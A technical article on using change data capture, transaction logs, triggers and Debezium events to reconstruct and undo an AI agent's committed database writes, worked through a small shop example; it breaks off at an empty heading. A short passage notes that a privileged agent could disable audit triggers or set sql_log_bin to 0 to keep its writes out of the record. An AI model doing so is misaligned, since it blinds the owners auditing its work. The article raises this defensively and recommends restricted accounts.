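# Using change data capture to reconstruct and reverse an AI agent's database writes

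## Committed writes, transaction logs and a worked example

Change data capture (CDC) means recording each change to a database's rows as a stream of events that other programs can read. Companies mostly use it to keep search indexes, caches and reporting databases synchronized with a main database. If the stream includes each row's values before and after a change, an engineer can also use it to work out what one program did to the data and to generate statements that restore the old values.

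This second use matters more now that AI agents write to databases. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses each action and carries it out through software tools, often including one that runs whatever database commands the model writes. Some of the resulting mistakes are drastic. In July 2025, Replit's coding tool deleted a whole database, as IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* recounts. Other mistakes leave a few wrong values among thousands of right ones, and people keep using the data. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed 435 works on persistent agents and found a rollback mechanism in only 27. Besides database rollback, that count includes ways to revert an agent's memory, unwind half-finished workflows and undo outside effects such as payments.

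### Transactions, and why rollback ends at commit

A relational database keeps its data in tables. Each row describes one thing, such as a customer, and each column holds one kind of fact about it, such as the customer's credit. The primary key is the column (or set of columns) whose value identifies exactly one row. A foreign key is a column holding the key of a row in another table, so an order can point to the customer who placed it. Programs read and change rows by sending SQL statements. INSERT adds a row, UPDATE changes one, DELETE removes one and SELECT only reads.

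A single business operation often needs several such statements. The *Transactions* page of the manual for PostgreSQL, an open-source database, gives the example of a $100 payment from Alice to Bob. The payment takes four updates, two to the customers' balances and two to their bank branches' totals, and a crash partway through could debit Alice without crediting Bob. A transaction prevents this by grouping database operations so that either all of them take effect or none do. The program sends BEGIN, then the four updates, then COMMIT. If Alice's balance has gone negative, the program can send ROLLBACK instead of COMMIT, and the database cancels all the updates made since BEGIN.

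Committing a transaction makes its changes permanent. According to Oracle's *Committing Transactions*, it also makes them visible to other users and releases the locks that kept others from changing the same rows. Once the changes are committed, "you cannot undo them with a ROLLBACK statement". SQL Server follows the same rule. Microsoft's *ROLLBACK TRANSACTION* gives one exception, for a transaction nested inside another that is still open. The inner transaction can still be rolled back because its COMMIT did not make its changes permanent.

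Databases do not roll back committed transactions, and Jim Gray's 1981 paper *The Transaction Concept* explains why. If one transaction reads another's uncommitted changes and the writer then aborts, the database must undo the reader's work too, but the reader may already have committed. Databases avoid this problem by hiding a transaction's changes from everyone else until it commits, so rollback is safe because nobody else has acted on the data. Once the changes are visible, a clerk or a scheduled job can act on them within milliseconds, and cancelling the original write no longer cancels what followed from it. A commit also promises that the changes are permanent. In PostgreSQL's bank example, Bob may have withdrawn cash and left, and the bank does not want the debit to disappear after that.

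An AI agent's writes tend to commit early. By default, PostgreSQL runs in what PostgreSQL's *BEGIN* calls autocommit mode, where a statement sent without a preceding BEGIN is its own transaction and commits as soon as it succeeds. An agent that sends an UPDATE without BEGIN can therefore no longer roll it back by the time the reply arrives.

Holding a whole agent session (one run of an agent on one task) inside a single open transaction may work for a short task, but the transaction would keep its locks while the model runs, and everyone else who needed those rows would have to wait. Gray worried about the same problem with travel bookings that last for days. He estimated that deadlocks, in which transactions wait for each other forever, grow with the square of the number of transactions running at once and with the fourth power of their size. An open transaction also doesn't help with an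 error that somebody discovers the next morning. An agent session will therefore usually contain many committed transactions, which rollback can't undo.

### Correcting a transaction with another transaction

The effects of a committed transaction, in Gray's words, "can only be altered by running further transactions". In his example, a company that has underpaid an employee leaves the original payment on record and pays the difference in a second transaction. Gray traced this practice back to bookkeeping on clay tablets and paper, where accountants never alter the books. They annotate an error and add a new entry to offset it, so the books remain a complete history of the business.

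He also described a case much like an agent session. A travel agent books flights, a car and a hotel for a customer, and each booking is a committed transaction with a different company. When the customer cancels the trip, the travel agent cannot abort any of them and must run a cancelling transaction for each. Gray proposed that each step should return the name and parameters of its cancelling transaction when it completes, and that the system should keep these in a log open to users and applications. Where nothing else worked, the cancelling transaction might just send a person a request for help.

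A further transaction can either undo a committed one or compensate for it. An undo transaction consists of inverse statements, each of which restores the old row values recorded in a change event. A change event is a record in the stream for one inserted, updated or deleted row. Compensation is a new action that makes up for what the committed transaction did, without necessarily restoring the old values. The extra pay is compensation, since the employee's account never returns to its balance before the first payment. Software can generate an undo transaction mechanically if it has the old values, but compensation requires a person or program to take into account what the original transaction was for.

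### The transaction log as a history of changes

The most likely source of the old values is the transaction log, the file in which a database records changes for recovery or replication. It is called the write-ahead log (WAL) in PostgreSQL, the redo log in Oracle and the binary log, or binlog, in MySQL.

PostgreSQL keeps a log mainly so that it can recover from crashes. According to PostgreSQL's *Write-Ahead Logging (WAL)*, the server may change the data files only after it has written a description of the change to the log and flushed it to permanent storage. A commit therefore needs only the log to be safe on disk, and the server can update the data files later. After a crash, the server rereads the log and redoes any changes that had not reached the data files. interdb.jp's *Write Ahead Logging (WAL)*, a guide to PostgreSQL's internals, explains that this takes much less work than writing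 out whole pages of data for every changed row.

To do this job, the log must contain the changes in order and with enough detail to repeat them. This also makes it a history of the changes, although it wasn't designed for auditing. PostgreSQL's *Continuous Archiving and Point-in-Time Recovery (PITR)* describes how an administrator can restore an old backup and replay the archived log up to any later moment, which rebuilds the database as it stood then. Change data capture also uses the log, reading it as a sequence of row changes.

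MySQL's binlog is used to replicate data to other servers and to bring restored backups up to date, while crash recovery relies mainly on a separate log belonging to the storage engine. According to MySQL's *The Binary Log*, the server collects a transaction's changes until COMMIT and then writes them out together, so the binlog follows commit order. This layout suits reconstruction well, but the binlog omits SELECT statements, so it doesn't record who read what.

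In the log that Gray described, each record gives the transaction, the time, the type of operation, the object, and the old and new values. The database uses the old value to undo a transaction that fails halfway and the new value to redo one that committed. A log used only to redo changes doesn't need old values, and whether an actual log includes them depends on the product and its settings.

### What the agent did, in two kinds of record

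The example from here on is a small shop. Before the agent starts, the shop's database holds three customers and two orders, and its refunds and shipments tables are empty.

| Customer | Credit |
|---|---|
| 7 | 100 |
| 8 | 40 |
| 9 | 10 |

| Order | Customer | Status | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 501 | 7 | open | 60 |
| 502 | 8 | open | 25 |

An agent that is confused about its task now commits three transactions, T1, T2 and T3. Together they make six changes to five rows, because the agent changes customer 8's row twice.

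| Transaction | Row | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Customer 7 | credit 100 | credit 0 |
| T1 | Customer 8 | credit 40 | credit 50 |
| T2 | Order 502 | customer 8, open, total 25 | no row |
| T2 | Order 504 | no row | customer 8, open, total 35 |
| T3 | Order 501 | open | cancelled |
| T3 | Customer 8 | credit 50 | credit 90 |

This table is a row record. Its "Before" column holds the before-images, the values just before each change, and its "After" column the after-images. Most agent software keeps something else, a record of tool calls, which for T1 might read:

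```sql
BEGIN;
UPDATE customers SET credit = 0 WHERE id = 7;
UPDATE customers SET credit = credit + 10 WHERE id = 8;
COMMIT;
```

The second statement can be reversed from its text by subtracting 10, but the first cannot, because it doesn't contain the number 100. Deletions are even harder to reverse. If the agent removed order 502 with a statement such as "delete the open orders of customer 8", the tool-call record contains neither the order's number nor its total. The record may also include statements that failed or whose transaction later rolled back, and it will miss rows changed indirectly by a trigger (a procedure the database runs automatically when a table changes).

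MySQL's binlog can store either the SQL text of each statement (statement-based logging) or each changed row (row-based logging). The text takes far less space when one statement changes many rows, but MySQL's manual lists statements whose text does not determine their effect. For example, a DELETE with a LIMIT clause and no ORDER BY does not specify which matching rows to remove, so two servers that run it on the same data may delete different rows. A statement-based log can even contain an event for a DELETE that matched no rows. Row-based logs are therefore more reliable for reconstruction.

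The tool-call record is still worth keeping because it connects a write to a task and a session. It also shows what the agent was trying to do, which the six row changes alone do not. MySQL has a setting that stores the original statement alongside the row events, which recovers some of this context. Avinash Rajeev of the consultancy PwC, interviewed by IT Brew, would go further and leave critical updates to deterministic scripts that write their own "undo file", containing the original state or the exact inverse operation. That is sound advice for planned changes, and a row record that includes before-images supplies much of the same information for unplanned ones.

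### What should "undo the agent" mean?

Nobody notices the agent's errors straight away, and the shop carries on. Four more transactions commit:

- T4: a clerk adds 20 to the credit of customer 7, which goes from 0 to 20.
- T5: a scheduled job sees that order 501 is cancelled and inserts a refund of 60.
- T6: the warehouse inserts a shipment that refers to order 504.
- T7: another user raises the credit of customer 9 from 10 to 30.

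| Row | Before T1 | After T7 |
|---|---|---|
| Customer 7 | credit 100 | credit 20 |
| Customer 8 | credit 40 | credit 90 |
| Customer 9 | credit 10 | credit 30 |
| Order 501 | customer 7, open, total 60 | customer 7, cancelled, total 60 |
| Order 502 | customer 8, open, total 25 | no row |
| Order 504 | no row | customer 8, open, total 35 |
| Refund for order 501 | no row | amount 60 |
| Shipment for order 504 | no row | one row |

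The owner now asks for the agent's work to be undone. The bluntest way is to return the whole database to its state before T1. This removes all the agent's changes, but it also removes T7, which had nothing to do with the agent. The refund and the shipment disappear from the tables too, though the money may have reached the customer and the parcel may be on its way. Gray classed such operations as "real" actions, which cannot be undone; his examples included cash dispensers and airplane wings.

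A narrower approach is to restore only the five rows the agent changed. Customer 9 then correctly keeps the credit of 30, but customer 7 goes back to 100, which erases the clerk's 20. Order 501 is open again even though a refund has already been issued against it. Order 504 must be deleted, but a shipment refers to it, so the database may refuse the deletion if it enforces that foreign key.

The owner may want the database as it would have been had the agent never run. It would contain no refund, because the job would have found order 501 open, and no shipment for order 504, because that order would not exist. The warehouse might have shipped order 502 instead. Customer 7's balance is harder to determine. Gray held that undoing one transaction's update should preserve a later update to the same item, and observed that this is possible for additions and subtractions if the log stores the difference.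 The agent subtracted 100, so adding 100 to the current 20 gives 120. That is correct if the clerk added the 20 as a bonus that was due anyway. If the clerk added it because the customer had complained about an empty account, the correct balance is 100. Neither the row record nor the agent's tool calls contain the clerk's reason.

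## Capturing changes from the log, with triggers or by polling

A team that wants a row record of T1 to T3 has to collect it while the agent works or soon afterwards. Three methods are common. Query-based capture, or polling, queries the tables at intervals for changed rows. Trigger-based capture runs a small procedure in the database whenever a row changes. Log-based capture reads the transaction log.

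### Polling the tables

Polling needs a column that shows when a row last changed, usually a timestamp or a version number that goes up with each update. Suppose both of the shop's tables have a timestamp column, `updated_at`. A program that last looked at 10:00 asks for everything newer:

```sql
SELECT * FROM customers WHERE updated_at > '2026-09-01 10:00:00';
SELECT * FROM orders    WHERE updated_at > '2026-09-01 10:00:00';
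```

If this query runs just after T3, it returns four rows: customer 7 with a credit of 0, customer 8 with 90, order 501 as cancelled, and the new order 504. It can't return order 502, because that row no longer exists. It also misses the 50 that T1 gave customer 8, because T3 has overwritten it. It returns no old values, so the program can recover customer 7's earlier credit of 100 only if it kept a copy of the table from an earlier poll.

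A poll after T7 is even less useful. It returns a credit of 20 for customer 7, the combined result of the agent's write and the clerk's. Comparing this with the earlier copy shows a drop from 100 to 20, but not that two writers caused it.

More frequent polling catches more of the intermediate values but still misses deletions. Some applications avoid this problem by setting a "deleted" flag instead of deleting rows, but an agent that writes its own SQL may not follow that convention. The agent may also leave the timestamp unchanged. PostgreSQL does not refresh `updated_at` on its own, so polling will miss an update unless the agent's UPDATE or a trigger sets that column.

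Polling can also miss changes made in slow transactions. Suppose a transaction stamps a row at 10:00:01 and commits at 10:00:05. A poll at 10:00:03 can't read the uncommitted change, and the next poll reads only rows stamped after 10:00:03, so polling never captures the change. Overlapping the time windows fixes this if the overlap is longer than the slowest transaction. That is hard to guarantee when an agent keeps a transaction open while it waits for its model to respond.

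### Triggers

A trigger can copy each change into an audit table. In PostgreSQL, the shop could set one up like this:

```sql
CREATE TABLE row_audit (
  id            bigint GENERATED ALWAYS AS IDENTITY PRIMARY KEY,
  txid          xid8 DEFAULT pg_current_xact_id(),
  table_name    text,
  operation     text,
  old_row       jsonb,
  new_row       jsonb,
  agent_session text
);

CREATE FUNCTION log_row() RETURNS trigger LANGUAGE plpgsql AS $$
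BEGIN
  INSERT INTO row_audit
    (table_name, operation, old_row, new_row, agent_session)
  VALUES
    (TG_TABLE_NAME, TG_OP, to_jsonb(OLD), to_jsonb(NEW),
     current_setting('shop.agent_session', true));
  RETURN NULL;
END $$;

CREATE TRIGGER customers_audit
AFTER INSERT OR UPDATE OR DELETE ON customers
FOR EACH ROW EXECUTE FUNCTION log_row();
```

The orders table needs its own trigger, and so does every table added later. The function runs once for each changed row, inside the transaction that changed it. `OLD` and `NEW` hold the row's values before and after the change. For T1 to T3, the function writes six audit rows, including both changes to customer 8 and the full contents of order 502. If a transaction rolls back, so do its audit rows, so the audit table lists only committed changes.

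The last value in the function comes from a session variable, which the agent's software can set on its database connection. This lets the trigger label each change with its agent session at the time of the write.

The main drawback of triggers is that each changed row causes a second write, and the agent's transaction can't commit until all of these are done. An UPDATE of 100,000 rows adds 100,000 inserts, and the transaction holds its locks while they run. The database must also write the audit rows to its transaction log. The slowdown is worth measuring on the shop's own workload, because it depends on the shop's rows, indexes and hardware. A bug in the trigger function is also more serious than one in a separate capture program, because an error inside a trigger makes the original write fail.

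An account with enough privileges can switch triggers off. In PostgreSQL, a table's owner can run `ALTER TABLE customers DISABLE TRIGGER customers_audit`, and a superuser can set `session_replication_role` to `replica`, which stops ordinary triggers from firing in that session. People do both to speed up bulk imports, and an agent might do so for the same reason. The shop should therefore give the agent an account that does not own the tables and cannot update or delete rows in `row_audit`.

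### Reading the transaction log

RTInsights' *What Is Change Data Capture and Why Should You Care?* compares a log-based capture tool to another replication client, because the tool receives every change the main database applies, including deletions. The tables need no special columns. For the shop, the log contains all six of the agent's changes. It also contains T4 to T7, because the database logs row changes no matter which program made them. The shop will need those later changes to check whether anyone has touched the agent's rows since, but somebody first has to work out which changes were the agent's.

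The capture program reads the log separately from the agent's transaction, so the agent does not have to wait for an extra insert per row. RTInsights puts the delay at milliseconds and considers the load on the database negligible. This slightly understates the load, because the server has to log some extra information, decode it, and keep log files until the capture program has read them. Log-based capture is also harder to set up, because the administrator may have to reconfigure the database and each vendor has its own interface and event format.

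Many companies handle those differences with Debezium, an open-source tool with a connector for each supported database. According to Red Hat's *High level overview of Debezium*, the tool can capture deletions and, depending on the database and its configuration, old row values, the transaction ID and the statement that caused the change.

A privileged writer can also bypass log-based capture. In MySQL, an account with the right privilege can set `sql_log_bin` to 0, which keeps its session's writes out of the binlog. This is another reason to give the agent a restricted account.

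### One update on its way from PostgreSQL to Kafka

The first statement in T1 sets customer 7's credit to 0. PostgreSQL describes this change in a WAL record that includes the transaction's number. The record's fixed position in the log is its log sequence number (LSN). The record identifies the table by an internal number and the row by its place on a data page. This is enough for crash recovery, but not for another program to work out that the record concerns customer 7's credit. If `wal_level` is set to `logical`, the server adds the information needed to do so.

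Logical decoding turns WAL records back into changes to named tables and columns. A server process called the walsender does this for each reader. interdb.jp's *WAL Data Filtering and Buffering* describes how the walsender first discards records the reader doesn't need, such as changes to other databases and to indexes. It also discards changes to tables outside the publication, the list of tables the administrator has chosen to send. A company that set up its publication to feed a search index may have included only the product tables. To reverse an agent's writes, it needs to publish every table the agent can write to.

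The remaining changes go into the reorder buffer. Transactions run at the same time, so their records are mixed together in the log, and the buffer sorts them into a separate list for each transaction. In an example from interdb.jp, transactions 840 and 841 take turns writing. Transaction 840 inserts two rows and deletes one, while 841 inserts a row and updates another row twice. When 840 commits, the walsender sends its three changes in order. Transaction 841's changes stay in the buffer until it commits, with both updates to the same row kept as separate changes. The buffer holds T1's two updates in the same way.

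PostgreSQL holds waiting changes in a memory buffer, which an agent could fill by updating a million rows in one transaction. When the buffer passes its memory limit, PostgreSQL moves the largest transaction's changes to a file on disk and reads them back later. A large mistaken update therefore still reaches the stream, but more slowly.

At commit, an output plugin converts each change into a format the reader understands. Postgres Summit US's *Comparative Study of PostgreSQL CDC Plugins and Open-Source Consumer Ecosystems* (2026) covers three such plugins: pgoutput, which comes with PostgreSQL; wal2json, which produces JSON text; and decoderbufs, which produces a compact binary format for Debezium.

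The reader receives the changes through a replication slot, a named marker on the server that stores how far that reader has got. If Debezium stops for an hour, it can carry on from that position because the server keeps the log files that the slot still needs. A new slot starts from the time of its creation, so the shop has to create the slot before the agent's mistake to read T1 to T3 through it.

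Debezium usually runs inside Kafka Connect, a framework for moving data in and out of Apache Kafka. Kafka stores streams of messages in named topics, which any number of programs can read. Debezium turns each row change into an event and, by default, writes it to a topic for that row's table. T3 changed one row in customers and one in orders, so its two events go to separate topics, and a program that reverses T3 has to bring them back together. According to Red Hat's overview, an administrator can also send events from several tables to one topic.

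Reading changes from MySQL's log takes fewer steps because the server writes each transaction's changes to the binlog together when it commits, so a reader does not need to separate concurrent transactions. With row-based logging, the binlog contains an event that identifies the table, followed by events with the changed rows and a marker for the commit. Debezium reads the binlog through a client library and produces events in much the same form as for PostgreSQL. MySQL also does not need a slot created in advance, as PostgreSQL does. If row-based logging was on when the agent ran and the server still has the binlog files, the shop can start reading them afterwards.

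### What a Debezium event contains

The event for customer 7 might look like this. Its layout comes from a sample in Conduktor's *From PostgreSQL to a Kafka topic*, slightly shortened and filled in with the shop's data.

```json
{
  "before": { "id": 7, "credit": 100 },
  "after":  { "id": 7, "credit": 0 },
  "source": {
    "version": "3.6.1.Final",
    "connector": "postgresql",
    "name": "shop",
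    "ts_ms": 1788256800000,
    "snapshot": "false",
    "db": "shop",
    "schema": "public",
    "table": "customers",
    "txId": 901,
    "lsn": 24023128
  },
  "op": "u",
  "ts_ms": 1788256800045
}
```

The `op` field gives the type of operation. ifkarsyah's *Debezium Series, Part 3* lists five codes: `c` for an insert ("create"), `u` for an update, `d` for a delete, `t` for emptying a whole table with TRUNCATE, and `r` for a row that Debezium read in a snapshot. Debezium can take a snapshot when it first starts, because the database may have discarded the older parts of its log. An `r` event means only that the row existed when Debezium read it. A program that generates undo statements must skip these events, because if it treated them as inserts, it would generate a delete for every row in the snapshot.

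The `before` and `after` fields hold the before-image and the after-image. An insert has no `before` and a delete has no `after`. Here `before` contains the 100 the shop needs, but only because the example assumes the table's replica identity is FULL. With PostgreSQL's default setting, the field would be empty. *Clarify presence of old values when not using REPLICA IDENTITY FULL*, an entry in Debezium's issue tracker, corrects Debezium's manual to say that an update that doesn't change the primary key carries no old values, not even the key.

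The `source` block gives the change's database, schema and table, its transaction number (`txId`) and its position in the log (`lsn`). T1's other event, for customer 8, has the same `txId`, so a program can use it to group the two updates. The timestamp inside `source` is the database's time for the change, and the outer timestamp is when Debezium processed it, in this case 45 milliseconds later. Nothing in the event shows that an AI agent made the change.

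Some common Debezium settings make events less useful for reversal. Red Hat's overview describes filters that leave out tables or columns and masks that hide sensitive values. If the shop masks its customers' email addresses, it can't restore an address from the stream after an agent has overwritten it. Another setting passes on only the `after` part of each event, because many receiving systems, such as search indexes, need just the new row. To reverse writes, the shop should archive the full events before this step.

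The capture software can also introduce errors. *Debezium 3.6.1.Final Released* (Cranford, 2026) lists fixes for corrupted row identifiers in Oracle events, wrongly mapped unsigned integers from MySQL, and problems with PostgreSQL dates before the year 1. These are unusual cases, but an undo statement built from an incorrect event would write the incorrect value. It makes sense to run a recent version and to compare some events with the actual rows before relying on the stream.

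### Aurora DSQL's merged changes

Reading committed changes from a database doesn't always capture every change a transaction made. AWS's *Change data capture streams* explains that Amazon Aurora DSQL, a distributed database that accepts PostgreSQL-style SQL, combines a transaction's changes to the same row before publishing them. The stream contains one record for each row with a net change, showing only the row's final state.

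This doesn't change the number of records for T1 to T3 as they happened. The agent changed customer 8 twice, but in separate transactions, so the stream would contain six records. If the agent had done all its work in a single transaction, the stream would contain five, and customer 8 would appear only with a credit of 90. PostgreSQL's logical decoding would keep both updates, as it does for transaction 841 in interdb.jp's example. If the agent had also inserted a refund and deleted it before committing, Aurora DSQL would have no net change to report for that refund.

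The missing 50 does not matter much for reversal, because an undo would return customer 8 to 40 anyway. The bigger problem is that a record of the final state does not contain the 40, so the shop would have to find it in an earlier record for the same row or in a backup. The intermediate values matter more to someone investigating what the agent did, because without them a series of wrong writes and corrections may look like one small change or no change at all.

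AWS recommends that users who need a record for every SQL statement run each statement in its own transaction. An agent in autocommit mode already does this. For other work it is a bad idea, because it gives up the protection of grouping statements in a transaction. Even with one transaction per statement, the stream would have no record of a statement that matched no rows. A log of the agent's tool calls is a better source for a complete list of statements, and the shop can keep one without breaking up its transactions.

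AWS also warns that records can arrive twice or out of order. Each record includes its commit time, which the receiving program can use to sort the records. A record with the same commit time and primary key values as an earlier one is a duplicate.

### Choosing a method

Log-based capture is the best starting point for most teams because it covers tables and programs that nobody anticipated and adds little to the time each write takes. Triggers are a reasonable alternative if the hosting provider doesn't allow access to the log. They can also supplement log-based capture on a few important tables where a direct label for the agent session justifies the extra writes. Polling misses too much to be used for reversing an agent's work, but it may be good enough for keeping a report up to date.

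| Method | What it records | What it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polling | The current values of rows whose timestamp or version has changed; four of the agent's six changes if it runs after T3 | Deletions, intermediate values, old values, and updates that don't set the timestamp | Repeated queries and an extra column in each table |
| Triggers | Old and new values of every changed row, with session variables; all six changes | Tables without a trigger, and writes made while triggers are off | An extra write per changed row, inside the agent's transaction |
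| Log, in PostgreSQL or MySQL | Each logged row change from any program, with its transaction; all six changes | Tables outside the publication or filters, and old values if the settings omit them | More complex set-up, extra log data and storage, and decoding work |
| Log, in Aurora DSQL | The final state of each changed row per transaction; six changes, or five if the agent uses one transaction | Earlier states within a transaction, and rows with no net change | A separate Kinesis data stream, plus sorting and removal of duplicates |

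## Old row values in PostgreSQL and MySQL change streams

All six of the agent's changes reach a log-based stream, but the stream may not contain enough data to reverse them. Reversing an insert requires only the new row's key, which is in the after-image. Reversing an update requires the old value of every column it changed, and reversing a delete requires the whole old row, so both need the before-image. If the database didn't log the old values during the write, the capture program can't look them up later because the table no longer holds them.

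By default, MySQL logs all of a row's old values when the row changes, but PostgreSQL does not. A team that uses Debezium only to feed a search index may not notice the missing values until it needs to reverse an agent's mistake.

### PostgreSQL's replica identity

PostgreSQL logs old values mainly for subscribers. A subscriber is a second PostgreSQL server that receives changes from the first, the publisher, and applies them to its own copy of the tables. To apply an update or a delete it has to find the right row, and a key is enough for that. A table setting called replica identity controls which old values the publisher logs. PostgreSQL's manual lists four modes:

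| Mode | Old values in the log |
|---|---|
| DEFAULT | The primary key columns, or nothing if the table has no primary key |
| USING INDEX | The columns of one chosen unique index, all of which must be NOT NULL; nothing if someone drops the index |
| FULL | All columns |
| NOTHING | None |

In the DEFAULT and USING INDEX modes, the server normally logs old values for an update only if it changes one of the listed columns. Paquier (2014) tested this in *Postgres 9.4 feature highlight* on a table with columns a, b and c and a primary key on a and b. Under DEFAULT, an update of c produced an event with only the new values, while an update of a also produced the old a and b. After he switched the table to FULL, another update of c produced the complete old row.

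Paquier read the changes with test_decoding, a plugin that comes with PostgreSQL and prints them as text. For the shop under DEFAULT, it would print T1's update of customer 7 and T2's deletion of order 502 like this:

```text
table public.customers: UPDATE: id[integer]:7 credit[integer]:0
table public.orders: DELETE: id[integer]:502
```

No program can build an inverse from either line. The update shows that the credit is now 0 but not that it used to be 100, and the deletion shows which order has gone but not what was in it. Under FULL, the same two changes look like this (with line breaks added):

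```text
table public.customers: UPDATE:
  old-key: id[integer]:7 credit[integer]:100
  new-tuple: id[integer]:7 credit[integer]:0
table public.orders: DELETE:
  id[integer]:502 customer_id[integer]:8 status[text]:'open' total[integer]:25
```

A program can now reverse both writes by setting the credit back to 100 and inserting order 502 again with its customer, status and total.

A change event can have a field with "old" in its name and still lack the old values. Golubenco (2023), in *On the performance impact of REPLICA IDENTITY FULL in Postgres*, shows an event that the wal2json plugin produced under DEFAULT after an update to a person's age. Its `oldkeys` section contains only the person's id. It's safer to test the stream by changing a non-key column and looking for its old value.

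USING INDEX can capture a few selected columns. When Paquier chose an index on c, PostgreSQL logged the old value of c when it was updated. The shop could create a unique index on a customer's id and credit, and PostgreSQL would then log the old credit whenever it changed, without the rest of the row. This might suit a very wide table with one critical column, but the log would still lack the other columns of a deleted row, and PostgreSQL would also have to update the index whenever credit changed.

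Tables without a usable replica identity need attention before an agent gets access to them. Jungwirth's *Postgres REPLICA IDENTITY* (2024) reports tests on PostgreSQL 17 in which the server let an administrator add such a table to a publication but then rejected every update and delete on it. This stops an agent from changing the table unrecorded, but it also blocks updates and deletes from the shop's own programs. If the capture tool reads the log without a publication, the writes succeed but the identity is missing. According to an entry in Debezium's issue tracker, *Clarify expectations for replica identity and key-less tables*, tables without a key may produce no update or delete events.

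### Large values and Debezium's placeholder

PostgreSQL stores rows on 8 kB pages, which may be too small for a long text or a large JSON document. When a row grows past about 2 kB, the server compresses its largest values and, if that isn't enough, moves them to a separate table and leaves a pointer in the row. PostgreSQL calls this TOAST (The Oversized-Attribute Storage Technique).

Suppose the customers table also has a `profile` column with several pages of text. T1 changes customer 7's credit but not the profile, so PostgreSQL keeps the old pointer to the text and doesn't log the text again. The pgoutput message marks the column as an unchanged TOASTed value and omits its content. Debezium then puts the placeholder `__debezium_unavailable_value` in that column of the after-image.

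The placeholder does no harm to an inverse that sets only the credit, but it can damage data if a program writes whole rows back, because it is ordinary text and the database would accept it as the customer's new profile. A feature request in Debezium's tracker describes this problem in Debezium's own tool for copying events into another database, and asks for a way to leave such columns out of the UPDATE. In columns that don't hold text, the placeholder can make the event fail, according to an older report to Debezium that the maintainers closed as "Not a Bug". According to Fivetran's *TOASTed Column Values Appear as null*, its capture service delivers a null instead, which is harder to notice because the profile might really have been empty.

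A capture program can't reliably fetch the missing text from the table, since another transaction may have replaced it by then. Kapila, a PostgreSQL developer, argued on the project's mailing list that the server probably can't fetch it during decoding either, because decoding has access to past versions of the system catalogs but not of ordinary tables.

The loss is more serious if the agent rewrites the profile itself, because under DEFAULT the event contains the new text and the old text is not in the log.

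FULL fixes both problems. The server copies every large value into the logged old row, whether or not the update changed it. In Golubenco's example, a long `description` column was absent from the event under DEFAULT and appeared among the old values under FULL. The column was still missing from the new values, so a program that needs the complete new row has to take unchanged large values from the old one.

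FULL also prevents an error in PostgreSQL's own replication. A publication can have a row filter, which sends only rows that meet a condition. When an update makes a row meet the condition for the first time, the server sends it as an insert. In *Logical replication row filter loses unchanged toasted columns*, Kato (2026) found that an unchanged large value in such a row silently becomes NULL on the subscriber unless it belongs to the replica identity. The bug affects PostgreSQL 15 and later. A shop recovering old values from a filtered replica could find a NULL where the profile should be.

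### Gaps that remain under FULL

Debezium has sometimes mishandled values that PostgreSQL logged correctly. Debezium's *Unchanged toasted array columns are substituted with unavailable.value.placeholder* describes a table with `REPLICA IDENTITY FULL` and an array column containing the numbers 1 to 6. After an update to a different column, `before` had the right array, but `after` had 28 other numbers, starting 95, 95, 100, 101, which are the character codes of `__debezium_unavailable_value`. The user who reported this saw it in version 2.3.4 but not in 2.0. An inverse built from `before` would still be correct, but a program that first checked whether the row still matched `after` would wrongly conclude that somebody had changed the array since.

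Null values can also look like missing ones. Beaudoin (2017) reported in *BUG #14529* that, under FULL, test_decoding omitted expected columns from some old rows. Those columns appear to have been null in the output he posted, and the plugin leaves nulls out of the old row. A program that reads this format should treat a column missing from an old row as null under FULL and as unknown under DEFAULT, so it needs a record of which mode was in force when the agent wrote.

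Extremely large rows can make the write itself fail. Under FULL, PostgreSQL assembles the whole old row in memory, with a limit of about 1 GB. Vignesh, another contributor to the mailing list, showed an update failing on a row with three 400 MB columns, even though it changed only the row's id. Rows just below the limit are more dangerous because they can crash the server. The largest permitted log record is about 4 MB smaller than the largest permitted block of memory, so a row between those sizes passes the memory check, and the server detects too late that it can't log the row. Kapila crashed a server this way in September 2026 by deleting a row with a 1,021 MB text value.

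Melnikov had already reported this crash in 2025, and Paquier replied, "Perhaps the best answer is just to do nothing here." Kapila (2026), in *Avoid oversized WAL records when flattening REPLICA IDENTITY FULL tuples*, has since written a trial patch, but he doesn't think a fix should go into released versions. Few databases hold single rows this large. A team that stores video files in a table should move them elsewhere before switching that table to REPLICA IDENTITY FULL.

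### What FULL costs

The main drawback of FULL on the publisher is a larger log. AWS's *Avoiding performance issues with REPLICA IDENTITY FULL in RDS for PostgreSQL* estimates that each update record roughly doubles in size, because it contains the old and new values of every column. A delete record grows from a key to a whole row, while insert records stay the same. Large values can increase the log much more. If the shop adds 5 to a customer's credit under FULL, the server has to read the unchanged profile, decompress it and write it to the log. It also has to send the larger records to every reader.

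Golubenco arrived at the same doubling by reading PostgreSQL's source code. He then ran a benchmark at Xata, a database company that relies on these change events, before and after enabling FULL. He designed the workload to be close to a realistic worst case, with many large values and many updates. Peak CPU use rose from 30% to about 35%, and the replication slot fell slightly further behind. The result is encouraging, but he doesn't report the hardware, row counts or measured log volume, and the test left the server with plenty of spare capacity. A database already short of disk bandwidth could fare worse.

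Most of the warnings about FULL concern subscribers. A subscriber that receives an update has to find the matching row in its own copy of the table. Before PostgreSQL 16, if the table had no primary key or identity index, the subscriber read the entire table for every changed row. Since version 16 it can use other indexes, but AWS warns that it takes the first suitable one it finds. An index on order status would hardly help if thousands of orders were open. As the subscriber falls behind, the publisher has to keep more log files for it. In severe cases, the publisher's disk fills up and it stops accepting writes.

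These slow lookups shouldn't affect the shop, because both of its tables have primary keys. Golubenco points out that a subscriber uses the primary key if there is one, even in versions before 16. A program that only saves events to Kafka or to files doesn't look up rows. It can still fall behind for other reasons, so someone should monitor its slot.

AWS recommends the default replica identity for tables with a primary key, and suggests that capture programs rebuild full rows from a copy they keep themselves. This is reasonable for feeding a data warehouse. For reversing an agent's work, FULL is the better default on every table the agent can write to, because it takes one command per table and puts the old value in the same event as the new one. The exceptions are tables with both large values and frequent updates. In that case, the shop could move the profiles into a separate table, so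 that changing the credit no longer logs them.

Another option is to log the full old rows on a different server. Materialize's *FAQ* describes a "sidecar", a separate PostgreSQL server that holds copies of the tables and is the only one with FULL set. The main server sends it ordinary key-based changes. When the sidecar applies them to its complete rows, its own log records the full old values. The shop then has another server to run, though, and the stream carries the sidecar's transaction numbers, which makes it harder to trace a change to the agent's transaction.

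### MySQL and Oracle

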